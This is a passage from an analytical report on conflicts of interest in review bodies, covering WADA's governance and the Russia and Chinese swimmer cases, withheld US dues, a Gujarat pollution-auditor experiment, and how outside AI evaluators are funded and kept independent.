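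Dividing the seats between governments and sports bodies made sense because governments can pass laws and send police to search a team's hotel, while sports bodies decide who competes. But WADA monitors both groups. In January 2026 its Executive Committee included the presidents of the international wrestling and equestrian federations and the sports ministers of Ukraine and Australia, and its board included the presidents of the cycling, volleyball and table tennis federations.

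This does not always produce leniency. A minister has no obvious reason to protect a rival country's athletes and may even prefer to vote against them. Leniency is more likely when members expect to need it themselves one day, or when their side shares an interest in ending a scandal.

Under WADA's statutes, members lose their seats if WADA declares their country's national anti-doping organization non-compliant. This rule addresses the most obvious conflict of interest, but it takes effect only on the 1 January after the Executive Committee's decision. Before that decision, WADA relies on members to disclose their own conflicts.

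### The vote to reinstate Russia

WADA declared Russia's anti-doping agency, RUSADA, non-compliant in November 2015 and set conditions for its return. By 2018 the Russian authorities had still not met two of them, which were to publicly accept McLaren's findings on the state's role in doping and to give WADA the data and stored samples from the Moscow laboratory at the centre of the scheme.

In September 2018 WADA's Compliance Review Committee, which advises the Executive Committee, recommended a compromise on Russia's reinstatement. WADA would accept a letter in which Russia's sports minister accepted the findings of an IOC commission, which had blamed officials in his ministry, instead of McLaren's findings. Russia could hand over the laboratory data after reinstatement, by the end of the year. The Executive Committee agreed by nine votes to two, with one abstention. Linda Hofstad Helleland,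 WADA's vice-president and a Norwegian minister, voted against.

The committee then had six members from the Olympic movement and six from governments, counting the president and vice-president, so at least three of the nine votes for Russia came from governments. Many athletes and NADOs still saw the decision as a favour from the Olympic movement to a powerful member.

Beckie Scott, a Canadian Olympic champion in cross-country skiing, chaired WADA's athlete committee and sat on its Compliance Review Committee. She resigned from the review committee over its recommendation. She then put athletes' objections to the Executive Committee, where she had a seat but no vote, and said afterwards that Olympic officials had belittled her. A law firm WADA hired to investigate concluded in 2019 that nobody had bullied her, though it accepted that some remarks could have come across as harsh or disrespectful.

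WADA's leaders defended the compromise as the only realistic way to get the data. Russia missed the deadline, but WADA's experts copied the data in January 2019. The data later supported cases against well over a hundred athletes, but the experts also found that someone in Moscow had deleted and altered records before the handover. In December 2019 the Executive Committee declared RUSADA non-compliant again and imposed four years of sanctions, which CAS cut to two.

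The compromise obtained evidence that WADA had failed to get in three years of refusing to reinstate RUSADA. A committee with no ties to sport or governments might have accepted it too. But athletes could not tell whether it was a sensible bargain or a favour, because people with their own reasons to want Russia back held most of the votes. Scott's treatment doesn't bear on the merits of the bargain, but it showed how little an athlete without a vote could do in that room.

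### The 2018 package

WADA had started to redesign its governance before its vote on Russia. A working group began meeting in March 2017, with five members from sport, five from governments, two athletes, two people from national anti-doping organizations, two governance experts and an independent chair. Sport and governments, whose power was at stake, held ten of the seventeen places. The board approved the group's proposals in November 2018, two months after it let Russia back in.

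The most visible reform is that, since 2020, WADA's president and vice-president must be independent of both sport and governments. Before then, the two sides took turns holding the presidency, so the president always came from one of the bodies that WADA monitors. Craig Reedie, who chaired the Executive Committee when it reinstated Russia, was an IOC member. The new rule should keep both officers from having divided loyalties.

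For the first election, governments still nominated the president and the Olympic movement nominated the vice-president. The winners were Witold Bańka, who had been Poland's sports minister until weeks before he took office, and Yang Yang, a Chinese Olympic champion speed skater and former IOC member. Both had given up their posts, but each came from the side that had nominated them. The current rules require a six-month gap after leaving such a post, and a candidate now needs the signatures of two board members, one from each side.

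The package also added two independent members to the Executive Committee, so that it would include people who worked for neither sport nor governments. But sport draws up a list of at least two candidates for one of these seats, and governments do the same for the other. An independent member may therefore have no ties to sport and still owe the seat to the sports officials who nominated them.

A new Nominations Committee checks these candidates' backgrounds and recommends one name from each list, to stop either side from installing someone unqualified or too close to that side. The board may reject the committee's advice but must briefly say why. Three of the committee's five members are independent, and each side nominates one of the other two.

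The Nominations Committee also vets candidates for its own vacancies, but the Executive Committee appoints the Nominations Committee's members and can remove them by a two-thirds vote. They therefore depend on a committee whose independent members they vet. In practice this may do little harm, because overruling or removing one of them would attract attention. But it leaves the Nominations Committee better able to stop an embarrassing candidate than to resist a determined majority.

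### The 2020 to 2022 review

A second working group began in November 2020 under Ulrich Haas, a law professor. Its other six members were two athletes, two people from the sports movement and two from governments. National anti-doping organizations, which had held two places on the first group, had none. The board approved one set of changes in November 2021 and the rest in May 2022, and most took effect during 2023.

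WADA's officials must now follow a Code of Ethics that forbids them to yield to improper influence or retaliate against people who make complaints. An Ethics Officer from outside WADA investigates, and a panel of the Independent Ethics Board can fine officials or remove them from office. Seven of the Ethics Board's nine members are independent, but the Foundation Board appoints all nine and can remove them. The two members whom sport and governments choose sit on every five-person panel.

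Before a panel issues its ruling, it must also send the Executive Committee a summary of its deliberations and its provisional decision. The committee then has thirty days to comment or ask for more investigation. The president decides which committee members are too conflicted to take part, and nobody can appeal that decision. The panel can keep its provisional decision, but colleagues of the accused official may get to read and criticise it before it becomes final.

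WADA and the committee's chair used to appoint the members of the athlete committee that Scott led. Athletes now choose who sits on the twenty-member Athlete Council that replaced it, according to the Sports Integrity Initiative's *WADA Foundation Board unanimously approves further governance reforms* (2021), a copy of WADA's announcement. The IOC's and Paralympic committee's athlete commissions appoint five members, the federations' athlete commissions elect eight, and a panel with a majority of athletes picks the other seven.

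The council elects its own chair, who now has a vote on the Executive Committee. That answers Scott's complaint fairly directly. But thirteen of the twenty members come through sports bodies' commissions, and players' unions have no seats of their own.

WADA's board had grown from 34 members to 38 by 2006. The review brought it to 42 by adding two representatives of the Athlete Council and two of national anti-doping organizations (NADOs), the latter elected by a group that the NADOs choose. WADA kept the two sides equal by counting the athletes toward the Olympic movement's twenty seats and the NADOs toward the governments' twenty. Counting NADOs on the government side is awkward because the Code requires them to be independent of governments.

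Most board decisions need two-thirds of the votes. If all 42 members vote, 28 can pass a proposal and 15 can block it. The president, the vice-president, the two members from national anti-doping organisations and the six people in seats reserved for athletes have ten votes in total, too few to pass or block a proposal without help. The Olympic movement and governments each have enough votes to block one alone.

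Since 2023, only the president and vice-president may sit on both the board and the Executive Committee. The board supervises the committee, so other people who sat on both before then were supervising themselves.

WADA lengthened a new president's first term from three years to six, with one possible extension of three. Its stated reason was practical: the new waiting period and formal election process needed more time, according to Sport Resolutions' *WADA Foundation Board approves changes to Statutes and Governance Regulations*. The change also gives a president more time to make unpopular decisions before seeking re-election. A single nine-year term would remove the need to seek re-election. Bańka started under the old rules and is serving his third and last three-year term, which ends in December 2028.

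Re-election requires two-thirds of the votes, so a president who wants the last three years must keep both sides reasonably content. If no candidate reaches two-thirds, the sitting president stays on and the board must hold another election within a year.

### The sixteen seats in 2026

The Executive Committee had twelve members when it voted on Russia. It now has sixteen seats.

| Members of the Executive Committee | Seats | Who puts them forward |
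|---|---|---|
| President and vice-president (independent) | 2 | One board member from each side |
| Other independent members | 3 | Sport for one, governments for one, both jointly for the third |
| Chair of the Athlete Council | 1 | The Athlete Council |
| Olympic movement | 5 | The IOC coordinates the choice |
| Governments | 5 | Each of five world regions |

The committee has five independent seats, one athlete seat, five government seats and five sport seats. One of the sport seats goes to a member of the IOC's athlete commission, so at least two committee members are athletes or former athletes. In January 2026 the Americas' government seat was vacant.

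Sport and governments together still have ten of the sixteen votes, enough for a simple majority. But compliance decisions need two-thirds, which is eleven votes if everyone takes part, one more than sport and governments have.

Today's two-thirds rule and larger committee could have kept RUSADA suspended in 2018. The committee has since gained four seats, for three independent members and the Athlete Council's chair. If the original twelve had voted as they did and all four new members had voted against reinstatement, the count would have been nine to six, or 60 percent in favour, and RUSADA would have stayed suspended. If one of the four had voted in favour instead, the count would have been ten to five, exactly the two-thirds needed to reinstate it.

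The two-thirds rule protects the guilty equally well. Six members can block a finding of non-compliance against a country. Sport and governments each have five votes, so either group, if it votes together, needs only one more. Independent members therefore gain more influence over whether WADA forgives a country than over whether it punishes one.

How freely the ten can vote depends partly on WADA's standards of independence, which differ between members. All members must act in WADA's best interests and resist undue influence. The independent members and the Athlete Council's chair must also act in a personal capacity, which means they may not take directions from outside. Only the independent members are barred from holding office in sport or government.

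Governments openly use this freedom to coordinate. In March 2026, officials from about forty European countries met to agree on Europe's positions two weeks before an Executive Committee meeting, according to the Council of Europe's *CAHAMA 70th Meeting takes place in Strasbourg ahead of WADA Executive Committee* (2026). The year before, the same group had drafted a mandate for Europe's representative on the committee, according to decisions published by the Council of Europe. Such coordination is proper for a member who represents Europe's governments, but on compliance cases the member does something close to the job of a judge, for whom it would be improper.

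WADA would struggle to meet the standard it sets for national anti-doping organizations (NADOs). A NADO's oversight board may include sports and government officials only if they stay out of operational decisions. Such officials also sit on WADA's own Executive Committee, which manages the agency and decides cases.

### Critics who want seats and critics who want distance

iNADO pressed for changes during the second review. At its annual meeting in 2021, with 59 national and 14 regional agencies represented, members widely agreed that athletes needed to see greater independence before they could trust the system, Sport Resolutions (2021) reported. Fourteen athletes' groups and fourteen NADOs also made a joint appeal, in UKAD's *Athlete Groups and Anti-Doping Leaders join forces to call for further reforms*. They argued that athletes undergo all the testing and NADOs do most of it, yet neither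 had proper representation in WADA's governance or in the review of it.

The complaint about the review was fair as far as the NADOs were concerned, since they had no place on Haas's group. But the groups behind the appeal were not a cross-section of world sport. All fourteen agencies came from Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, and several of the athletes' groups were committees of a NADO or an Olympic committee.

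The appeal's signatories also wanted WADA to remove conflicts of interest and give NADOs a bigger role. These aims are hard to reconcile because WADA monitors NADOs too, so a NADO official who votes on compliance has the same kind of conflict as a federation president. NADOs have so far gained two board seats and none on the Executive Committee. That seems about right if the seats are meant to bring expertise, but too few if they are meant to balance the other two sides.

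Athletes have a better claim to seats because they must follow the rules but don't administer them. The US Anti-Doping Agency's *Facts following WADA Foundation Board meeting* said that athletes had less "voice and vote" at WADA than in American professional leagues. Players' unions negotiate the testing rules with those leagues, but Olympic athletes have no comparable union with the power to refuse rules.

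WADA replies that representation brings it legitimacy and money. Its guidelines tell board members to promote the Code at home, pass on decisions and, if they represent governments, help get dues paid on time. A minister who helped to adopt a rule is more likely to defend it in parliament. Olivier Niggli, WADA's director general, said support from members on all sides was an encouraging sign for the reforms.

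This is a strong argument for giving sport and governments seats on the board that sets the rules and the budget, but a weaker one for letting them decide individual cases. The Compliance Review Committee currently makes recommendations to the Executive Committee, which decides. WADA could keep the board as it is and give the Compliance Review Committee the final word, subject to an appeal to CAS. Half of that committee's six members, including its chair, are now independent, and none may take instructions from the body that nominated them.

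Governments already pay for national courts whose verdicts they cannot influence. They might resent doing the same here, but a minister who had no vote on a case could not be blamed at home for the result.

### Keeping the host away from the tests

After two reforms to the membership of WADA's governing bodies, the 2026 rule changed who makes a particular decision. It grew out of an outside review of how WADA had handled a case involving 23 Chinese swimmers. In December 2024 the Executive Committee responded to the review by setting up a working group on the independence of national anti-doping organizations (NADOs).

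The group then considered the host countries of major events. A government that has spent heavily on the Games has even more reason than usual to want medals. If its national anti-doping organization helps run the testing, the organization can affect how many tests each sport gets, which athletes are tested and when.

An honest agency cannot easily prove that it used this power fairly. Suppose a host agency can test twenty of the eighty rowers at a regatta. It tested its own eight rowers three times each in the spring and found nothing, so it uses all twenty tests on visitors it knows less about. That may be the best use of the tests, but an agency trying to protect its own rowers would choose the same twenty people.

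In June 2026 the working group recommended that an independent body, rather than the host NADO, plan the tests, select the athletes, collect some of the samples and handle the results at major events, according to Xinhua's *WADA to reinforce independence of anti-doping program at major events* (2026). Bańka said this would shield the events from allegations of bias, "whether justified or not".

WADA published draft rules for comment in July. They covered the Olympics, the Paralympics and senior world championships in Olympic sports, as Xinhua's *WADA proposes anti-doping rule changes for host nations at major events* (2026) reported. Host agencies could still gather intelligence, work with the police, check testing rooms before the event and educate athletes. These jobs depend on local knowledge and give host agencies much less say over who gets tested.

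The United States, which will host the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles, objected throughout. Sara Carter, director of the White House drug-policy office, wrote in an open letter in June that the plans would "undermine the trustworthiness of the performances of competitors", Associated Press (2026) reported. She also protested that WADA had excluded American officials from the meeting on the plans. The United States had lost its Executive Committee seat because it had not paid its dues.

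On 4 September Carter wrote to the IOC's president, Kirsty Coventry, urging the IOC's representatives on the Executive Committee to vote against the rule. She argued that it would raise costs, complicate the organisers' work and make it harder to hold the "cleanest Olympic Games in history". She also complained that WADA had marked the changes confidential and that the United States had learned of them only as an observer at a European meeting (马 and 王, 2026, *WADA执委同意提高兴奋剂检查独立性 洛杉矶奥运会东道主检查权责受限*).

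*WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition* (相, 2026) reported that the Executive Committee unanimously approved the rule in Belgrade on 10 September. From 1 January 2027, the host country's national anti-doping organisation (NADO) may not help plan tests or choose which athletes to test at the Olympic and Paralympic Games. Neither the NADO nor sample collectors from the host country may test the country's own athletes unless there is no reasonably practicable alternative. This exception covers only sample collection, so a shortage of staff would not let the host choose whom to test.

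The committee also narrowed the draft by removing world championships from the compulsory part and letting each federation decide whether to apply the rule at its own events. Niggli said people had raised concerns about cost and logistics during the consultation. These concerns may well be genuine, since a small federation cannot fly in sample collectors as easily as the IOC can, but federations also have a representative on the committee that made the rule optional for them.

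As a result, the rule is compulsory at the Games, where it changes least. Yang said in June that the Olympics already used an independent process, and that the group wanted to extend it to other major events and make it mandatory. The rule does prevent future Games organisers from quietly dropping that process. At a world championship, where a host agency may be more involved in the testing, athletes still depend on what the federation decides.

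Travis Tygart, who runs the US Anti-Doping Agency, raised a more basic objection than cost. In *Statement from USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart on WADA Leaders’ Intent*, he complained that WADA wanted to hand anti-doping at major events back to sport. If a host steps aside, someone else has to choose which athletes to test, and at the Olympics the IOC decides who that is. The IOC cares little which country wins, but it wants to avoid a scandal during the Games.

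Tygart also had an interest in the outcome, because his own agency stood to lose influence in Los Angeles. His objection still identifies the right thing to check, which is whether the replacement is free of the conflict that disqualified the host and of any other equally serious one. An organisation that wants no positive tests at all could be worse than one that only wants to protect a few hundred home athletes.

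### Exclusion inside an AI company

The host rule takes the decision away from the party with the most to gain and leaves that party the work it does better than others. No one has to judge whether the American agency, or any other, is honest. Ryan Pini, who chairs the Athlete Council, could therefore support the rule and say it was "not a criticism" of NADOs.

An AI company could likewise give the team about to launch a model no say in which safety tests to run, what score counts as a failure or which results reach the review body. The team would still give testers access to the model and explain strange-looking results. In the earlier power-grid example, the head of the product team could have attached a note saying that the test was badly designed, but could not have left the result out.

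Such a rule would need an exception, because sometimes only the people who built a model know how to run a test on it. Launch teams are always short of time, so they would probably use the exception often if they could grant it to themselves. Someone outside the team should have to approve each use and tell the review body about it.

Excluding people with a conflict of interest works best when only one part of an organisation has the conflict. A company can keep a launch team away from the tests, but the safety staff who replace it may hold company shares and know that a delay would lower their value. WADA has the same difficulty with its Executive Committee. It can ask one minister or federation president to leave the room, but it cannot exclude all the representatives of the governments and sports bodies that fund it.

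## Who pays the reviewers: withheld dues at WADA and an experiment with auditors

WADA charges the United States more than any other government, but the United States has not paid for 2024, 2025 or 2026, in protest at WADA's handling of a case involving Chinese swimmers. American officials say they want an accountable agency. Niggli, WADA's director general, says athletes suffer most when the money is missing. The dispute is an unusually public example of a funder withholding money from a reviewer, but it can't show what would have happened under a different way of paying. An experiment in India does show the effect of changing how reviewers are paid, though only for pollution auditors.

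### Twenty-three positive tests

Twenty-three swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a heart drug banned in sport at all times, at a national meet in Shijiazhuang, China, around New Year 2021. China's anti-doping agency, CHINADA, neither suspended them nor announced the results. Investigators from the Ministry of Public Security later reported traces of the drug in the kitchen of the swimmers' hotel. In June CHINADA concluded that the swimmers had unknowingly eaten contaminated food and that none had broken the rules.

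WADA could have appealed to CAS. Its scientists thought contamination was plausible because the concentrations were very low and the swimmers came from different parts of China but had stayed in the same place. Outside lawyers advised that an appeal would probably fail. Pandemic restrictions made it impractical to inspect the hotel. WADA did not appeal, and several of the swimmers won medals at the Tokyo Olympics that summer.

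The *New York Times* and the German broadcaster ARD made the case public only in April 2024. Critics pointed out that nobody had explained how a prescription heart drug got into a hotel kitchen. They also objected that CHINADA had not suspended the swimmers while it investigated, although the Code normally requires this for the drug. WADA had been tougher on Kamila Valieva, a Russian figure skater who tested positive for trimetazidine in December 2021. When a Russian panel accepted that she was not at fault, WADA appealed and won a four-year ban. WADA considered the evidence in the two cases quite different, and perhaps it was. But in the Chinese case the most important evidence came from the government whose Olympic team was at stake, and WADA could not collect its own.

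WADA commissioned a review from Eric Cottier, a former chief prosecutor of the Swiss canton of Vaud. RNZ (2025) described him as an investigator whom WADA had selected. WADA also set his two main questions, which were whether there had been bias or improper interference and whether its decision not to appeal was reasonable. He found no sign that WADA had favoured China and judged the decision reasonable. He could reach both conclusions without establishing how the drug got into the kitchen. They may well be right, but people who distrusted WADA had little reason to trust a reviewer it had picked.

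Cottier did criticise how WADA handled cases. WADA's *Working Group on the Cottier Report Implementation* (2024) turned his remarks, and those of a separate review for the swimming federation, into proposals:

- WADA should keep a structured file and chronology for each case and write a formal closing memo for unusual ones.
- Its database should raise an alarm when an agency takes unusually long to act on a positive test.
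- Its investigators should have criteria for deciding when to get involved. Until then they had none.
- An agency that doesn't want to pursue a positive test in the normal way should have to ask an independent expert for an opinion.
- Agencies should have 21 days to tell an athlete about a positive result and then 10 days to impose any mandatory suspension. If they miss the second deadline, others should be able to appeal quickly.

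The working group also noted that WADA had doubled its staff for this kind of case since June 2021 by adding two lawyers and two assistants. That implies about four people were handling such cases worldwide when the Chinese file arrived. A reviewer with so few staff has to accept most of what it receives, however independent its members are.

Rahul Gupta, who ran the White House drug-policy office under President Biden, was one of the working group's four members. He was helping to plan WADA's reforms the same month the US government let the deadline for paying its WADA dues pass.

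### What three years of missing dues cost

The table uses the amounts in Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026). The last column shows how much WADA loses if the Olympic movement, which matches what governments pay, does not cover its half of the gap.

| Dues for | President | US dues withheld | Loss including the matching share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Biden | $3,624,983 | $7,249,966 |
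| 2025 | Trump | $3,842,482 | $7,684,964 |
| 2026 | Trump | $3,957,756 | $7,915,512 |
| Total | | $11,425,221 | $22,850,442 |

WADA's 2027 budget is $56.3 million, 8.5 percent more than in 2026, so the 2026 budget works out to about $51.9 million. American dues are a little under 8 percent of the 2026 figure. If the Olympic movement sticks to the matching rule and reduces its own payment too, WADA loses about $7.9 million, or 15 percent. A government can therefore cost WADA nearly two dollars for every dollar it withholds. The Olympic movement could choose to pay its full share anyway, but when WADA cut its planned spending for 2025, it expected less money from the movement as well as from the United States and Russia.

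WADA ran a deficit of $3.1 million in 2024, slightly less than that year's American dues. It then restricted travel, held meetings online, paused some activities and left posts vacant. Carveth (2026) reports in *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist* that by November 2026 WADA's risk and audit committee considered finances the agency's biggest risk, and that WADA had cut some of the research funding it planned to award that year.

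WADA's leaders have given different accounts of the damage. In February Bańka said that WADA was "financially very stable" and that the American money was "not the biggest problem", as reported in WTOP's *At Olympics, anti-doping watchdog WADA rejects audit demand and calls on US* (2026). In November Stuart Kemp, the chief operating officer, warned the board that the consequences could be severe if nobody made up the shortfall. WADA has a reason to tell the government withholding money that the tactic isn't working, and to tell its other funders that it urgently needs their dues.

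Judging by WADA's accounts, the withheld dues have probably slowed its growth and hurt its research without threatening its survival. Its budget is growing again, partly because governments and the Olympic movement agreed in December 2025 to pay 3 percent more each year. By September 2026 WADA had received 88 percent of the government dues it had billed for the year. But its 2027 budget is still smaller than the $57.5 million it originally planned for 2025.

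Some countries miss payments for reasons other than protest. Russia says that it sent about $1.27 million for 2023 in December 2024, and that a bank in Luxembourg may have frozen the transfer because of sanctions over the war in Ukraine. Many poorer countries are also behind. Pells (2026) reported in *The World Anti-Doping Agency wants to ban Trump and U.S. government officials* that, according to one analysis, only 49 percent of African countries had paid for 2025. Few of these debts matter much to the budget. WADA billed Benin $1,365 for 2026, and the American dues are almost 2,900 times that amount.

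### The lost seat and the proposed ban

Under WADA's statutes, anyone representing a country that has not paid the previous year's dues automatically loses their seat on 1 January. Gupta lost his place on the Executive Committee this way in 2025, more than a year before his term was due to end. The rule stops governments from voting on how to spend money they haven't contributed. But a government that withholds dues to make itself heard also loses its vote. The United States, for example, had no seat when it opposed the host-country rule.

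WADA has considered a harsher penalty since 2020. The proposal would let it bar a government's officials from major sports events if the government deliberately withheld dues. Gupta led the Executive Committee in rejecting the idea in 2024. The proposal returned in March 2026, after he had left, without the fines that had caused legal difficulties. European governments had asked for advice on the legal problem. In September 2025 their anti-doping committee discussed an opinion by international lawyers on whether WADA could penalise states at all, according to the Council of Europe's *List of decisions* (2025).

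Taken literally, the rule could have kept Donald Trump out of the Olympics in Los Angeles. WADA said the rule would not apply retroactively and so would not cover the 2026 World Cup or the Games in Los Angeles and Utah. Pells noted that the draft contained no such exemption. In March the committee put off the decision until September, and at the end of November Carveth described WADA as still weighing the rule.

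WADA probably could not enforce a ban against the head of a host government, whose police guard the stadium. Gupta called the idea "ludicrous". A ban might work better on a sports minister who wants to be seen with medallists abroad, but that minister's country probably owes much less. If WADA keeps its promise to exempt the American events, the rule would put little pressure on the US government, whose debt matters most.

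The IOC had already made a stronger threat. When it awarded the 2034 Winter Games to Utah in July 2024, it reserved the right to take them away if the United States did not respect WADA's authority. Both sides have openly threatened to withhold something the other wants.

### Accountability or coercion

The best defence of withholding is that a dissatisfied government has few alternatives. Neither the swimmers who lost to the Chinese in Tokyo nor their governments had a right to appeal against CHINADA's decision. The United States had one vote on an Executive Committee of sixteen. Two administrations that agreed on little else withheld the money, and members of both parties in Congress supported them. *Statement from USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart on the U.S. Government Withholding* thanked Gupta and Congress and argued that WADA needed to change before the United States hosted the Olympics and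 other big events.

Besides withholding dues, the United States could use criminal law. In 2020 Congress passed the Rodchenkov Act without a dissenting vote, although WADA objected to key parts of it. The act lets American prosecutors charge people who organise doping at international competitions, even abroad. But it exempts athletes, and it gives the United States no say over how WADA judges cases. The main American complaint about the swimmers was how WADA had judged their case.

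From WADA's side, withholding dues looks like a rich member using money to get what it could not win by argument. American swimmers compete against Chinese ones, and WADA also monitors the American anti-doping agency. A government that thought WADA had been too harsh on its own athletes could also withhold its dues, and the more it normally paid, the more pressure it could apply. If other large contributors did the same, WADA would have to consider how much funding it might lose over every important decision.

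Whether withholding money threatens a reviewer's independence depends largely on what the funder demands. A US spending law signed in February 2026 sets aside $3.7 million for WADA but withholds it until outside auditors have reviewed the agency. As Carveth describes the law, WADA would not have to change any decision, and the auditors could conclude that it had done nothing wrong. This formal condition is milder than a demand that WADA reopen the swimmers' cases and ban them, which would be an attempt to decide those cases.

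WADA replies that it already has plenty of auditors. PwC checks its accounts every year, it has had a risk and audit committee since 2022, and it engaged an internal auditor in 2025, according to eNCA's *WADA shrugs off USA withholding dues*. Carter, Gupta's successor, wants an independent audit of compliance instead. She has a point, because checking WADA's accounts doesn't show whether it should have appealed in 2021. But WADA has as much reason to worry about an auditor whose terms the United States sets as the Americans had to worry about Cottier.

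On the evidence so far, withholding dues has cost WADA money but has not influenced it much. WADA began acting on Cottier's criticisms in September 2024, before the first missed deadline, although Washington had threatened for years to withhold money. Since then, WADA has not agreed to the audit and has adopted the host-country rule over American objections. This suggests considerable independence in practice from its largest government funder. It helps that WADA has many other funders. A review body that gets half its income from one company could not afford a three-year dispute in which that company withheld its payments.

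### Paying auditors from a common pool

In Gujarat, a state in western India, many factories must hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports too many violations may have trouble finding customers the next year.

Economists tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years, starting in 2009. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, took 473 factories in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and picked about half of them at random for the new system. The others continued to hire their own auditors. The new system differed in four ways:

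1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could not choose a lenient one.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool of money, not from the factory.
3. Engineers went back to a random sample of factories soon after the audit and repeated some measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

The engineers also measured pollution at factories under the old system, so the researchers could count false reports in both groups. Auditors under the old system reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when 59 percent actually did. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Across all the pollutants compared, about 29 percent of the old system's readings wrongly showed a factory within the limit. The new system cut this share by about 80 percent,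 to roughly 6 percent.

Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the factories where the pool paid them than at those that had hired them directly. Lack of skill or poor equipment therefore can't explain most of the false readings.

Average pollution from the factories also fell under the new system, by a modest 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the factories that had polluted most, which had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its toughest penalties for extreme violations. Better auditing might have achieved little if the regulator had been ignoring the reports.

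Because the researchers introduced the changes together, nobody can say how much each contributed. The repeat measurements may account for most of the improvement, in which case auditors would have been nearly as honest if factories had gone on choosing them. Or random assignment may have been enough by itself. Some auditors may also have done the measurements simply because the fixed fee covered the cost of a proper audit, which fees under the old system often didn't. Gujarat nevertheless adopted random assignment for its audits in 2015. The experiment is good evidence for the whole package, but it doesn't show whether the cheapest part would work alone.

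### How AI evaluators get paid

Outside evaluators, which test a company's models or inspect its safety practices, are in some ways more like Gujarat's auditors than like WADA. The developer often decides whom to invite, what they may test and for how long. Evaluators also have few possible customers, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models.

Evaluators get their money in several ways. Irregular, an Israeli-founded security company, tests how well models can hack and has worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2025, TechCrunch reported that Irregular had raised $80 million from investors, who will expect it to keep such customers. Donations fund METR, a Californian nonprofit that measures how well models can work on their own. It has said that it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and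 computing credits. Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute, so developers cannot cut its budget, but in 2025 it still relied on their voluntary cooperation to test models before release.

OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and that no payment depends on the results. This rules out the most direct form of pressure. But a factory owner in Gujarat could put pressure on an auditor without tying the fee to the result, because he could hire someone else the following year. OpenAI's promise would mean more if it also committed to keep inviting an evaluator after a damaging report.

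Declining payment does not remove this problem, because evaluators also highly value access to the model. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve the text because METR had received confidential technical information. There are legitimate reasons to protect trade secrets, but readers cannot see what an evaluator left out because it expected an objection.

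The best-known funding dispute concerns a test of mathematical ability rather than safety. Epoch AI, a research organisation, created FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for AI models. OpenAI paid for the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but this became widely known only after OpenAI announced a record score on the test in December 2024. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known either. In January 2025, Epoch's leaders admitted that they should have been more open and said their contract had restricted what they could disclose.

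In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of OpenAI's o3 model and reported a score of about 10 percent, well below the roughly 25 percent that OpenAI had announced in December. OpenAI had used an earlier version of the model with more computing power and a different set of problems, so the gap need not mean that anyone cheated. Encouragingly, Epoch still published an embarrassing score for a company that had funded its test. Money from a developer doesn't determine how an evaluator will behave, just as American dues didn't determine how WADA would vote.

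Pressure is more likely to affect a reviewer's findings when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose an evaluator gets 40 percent of its income from one developer, which has promised extra safeguards if its new model solves ten of the evaluator's forty hacking tasks. The model solves seven alone and four more after a small hint, so the evaluator could defend a score of seven or eleven. If its contract is up for renewal next month, it may report seven, mention the hints in a footnote, and believe it has been perfectly honest.

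A version of the Gujarat system would deal with this fairly directly. Developers would pay into a common fund, and someone independent of them would assign a qualified evaluator to each model. A second evaluator would repeat some of the tests without knowing the first one's results. Evaluators could earn more for accuracy, though only on tests with a clear right answer.

AI reviews present obstacles that the economists in Gujarat did not face. Many firms can measure smoke, but few can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and those few may already have worked with the developer. Choosing a reviewer at random from three candidates gives less protection than choosing from thirty. Two competent teams can get different results from the same model because one is better at drawing out what it can do, so a difference between them wouldn't prove that either had slanted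 its report. The developer would also have to give the second team the same access as the first.

Some people are trying to fund evaluators in other ways. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute in January 2026 to promote outside audits of AI companies. *Fortune* reported that it had raised $7.5 million by then, including donations from current and former employees of AI companies, but not from their executives. The institute develops standards for audits and does not plan to conduct audits itself. Donations on this scale can pay for research on how to audit, but probably not for a thorough audit of every major model.

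A common fund could also have payments withheld, as WADA did. If developers paid voluntarily, the biggest one could stop after an unwelcome report, and the fund might have to cut its work on everyone's models. WADA's automatic penalty would not help much, because a developer in a dispute with the evaluators might be glad to lose its connection with them. Collecting the money by law, or a few years in advance, would be safer. Until then, a company that wants credible evaluations could sign multi-year contracts that it cannot end because of a finding, and let an outside body choose the evaluators.

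## How reviewers are removed, dissolved or punished

The United States has withheld its dues from the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) for three years, with little effect. An organisation that replaces its own reviewers can get results much sooner. At its May 2017 congress, FIFA, football's world governing body, replaced the head of its governance committee and both heads of its ethics committee. Google closed an AI advisory council nine days after announcing it. At OpenAI, pressure from staff and investors forced out most of the directors who had dismissed the chief executive.

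### FIFA's committees

Few review bodies have acted as forcefully against their own organisation's leaders as FIFA's ethics committee. In 2012 FIFA split the committee into investigating and judging chambers. Gulf Times reported that by 2016 the committee had banned more than a dozen senior officials, including Sepp Blatter, FIFA's president for seventeen years.

Gianni Infantino succeeded Blatter in February 2016. In May the congress, in which every national federation has a vote, let FIFA's council, which Infantino chairs, appoint and dismiss members of the ethics committee and the audit and compliance committee. The vote was 186 to one, according to SBS's *FIFA reformer Scala quits over loss of independence*. Domenico Scala, who headed the audit and compliance committee, resigned the next day. He said the council could now obstruct any investigation of its members by dismissing the committee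 in charge, according to Accountancy Age's *Scala quits FIFA audit brief after being ‘undermined’* (2016). Scala also chaired the panel that set Infantino's salary, and the two had reportedly quarrelled about it.

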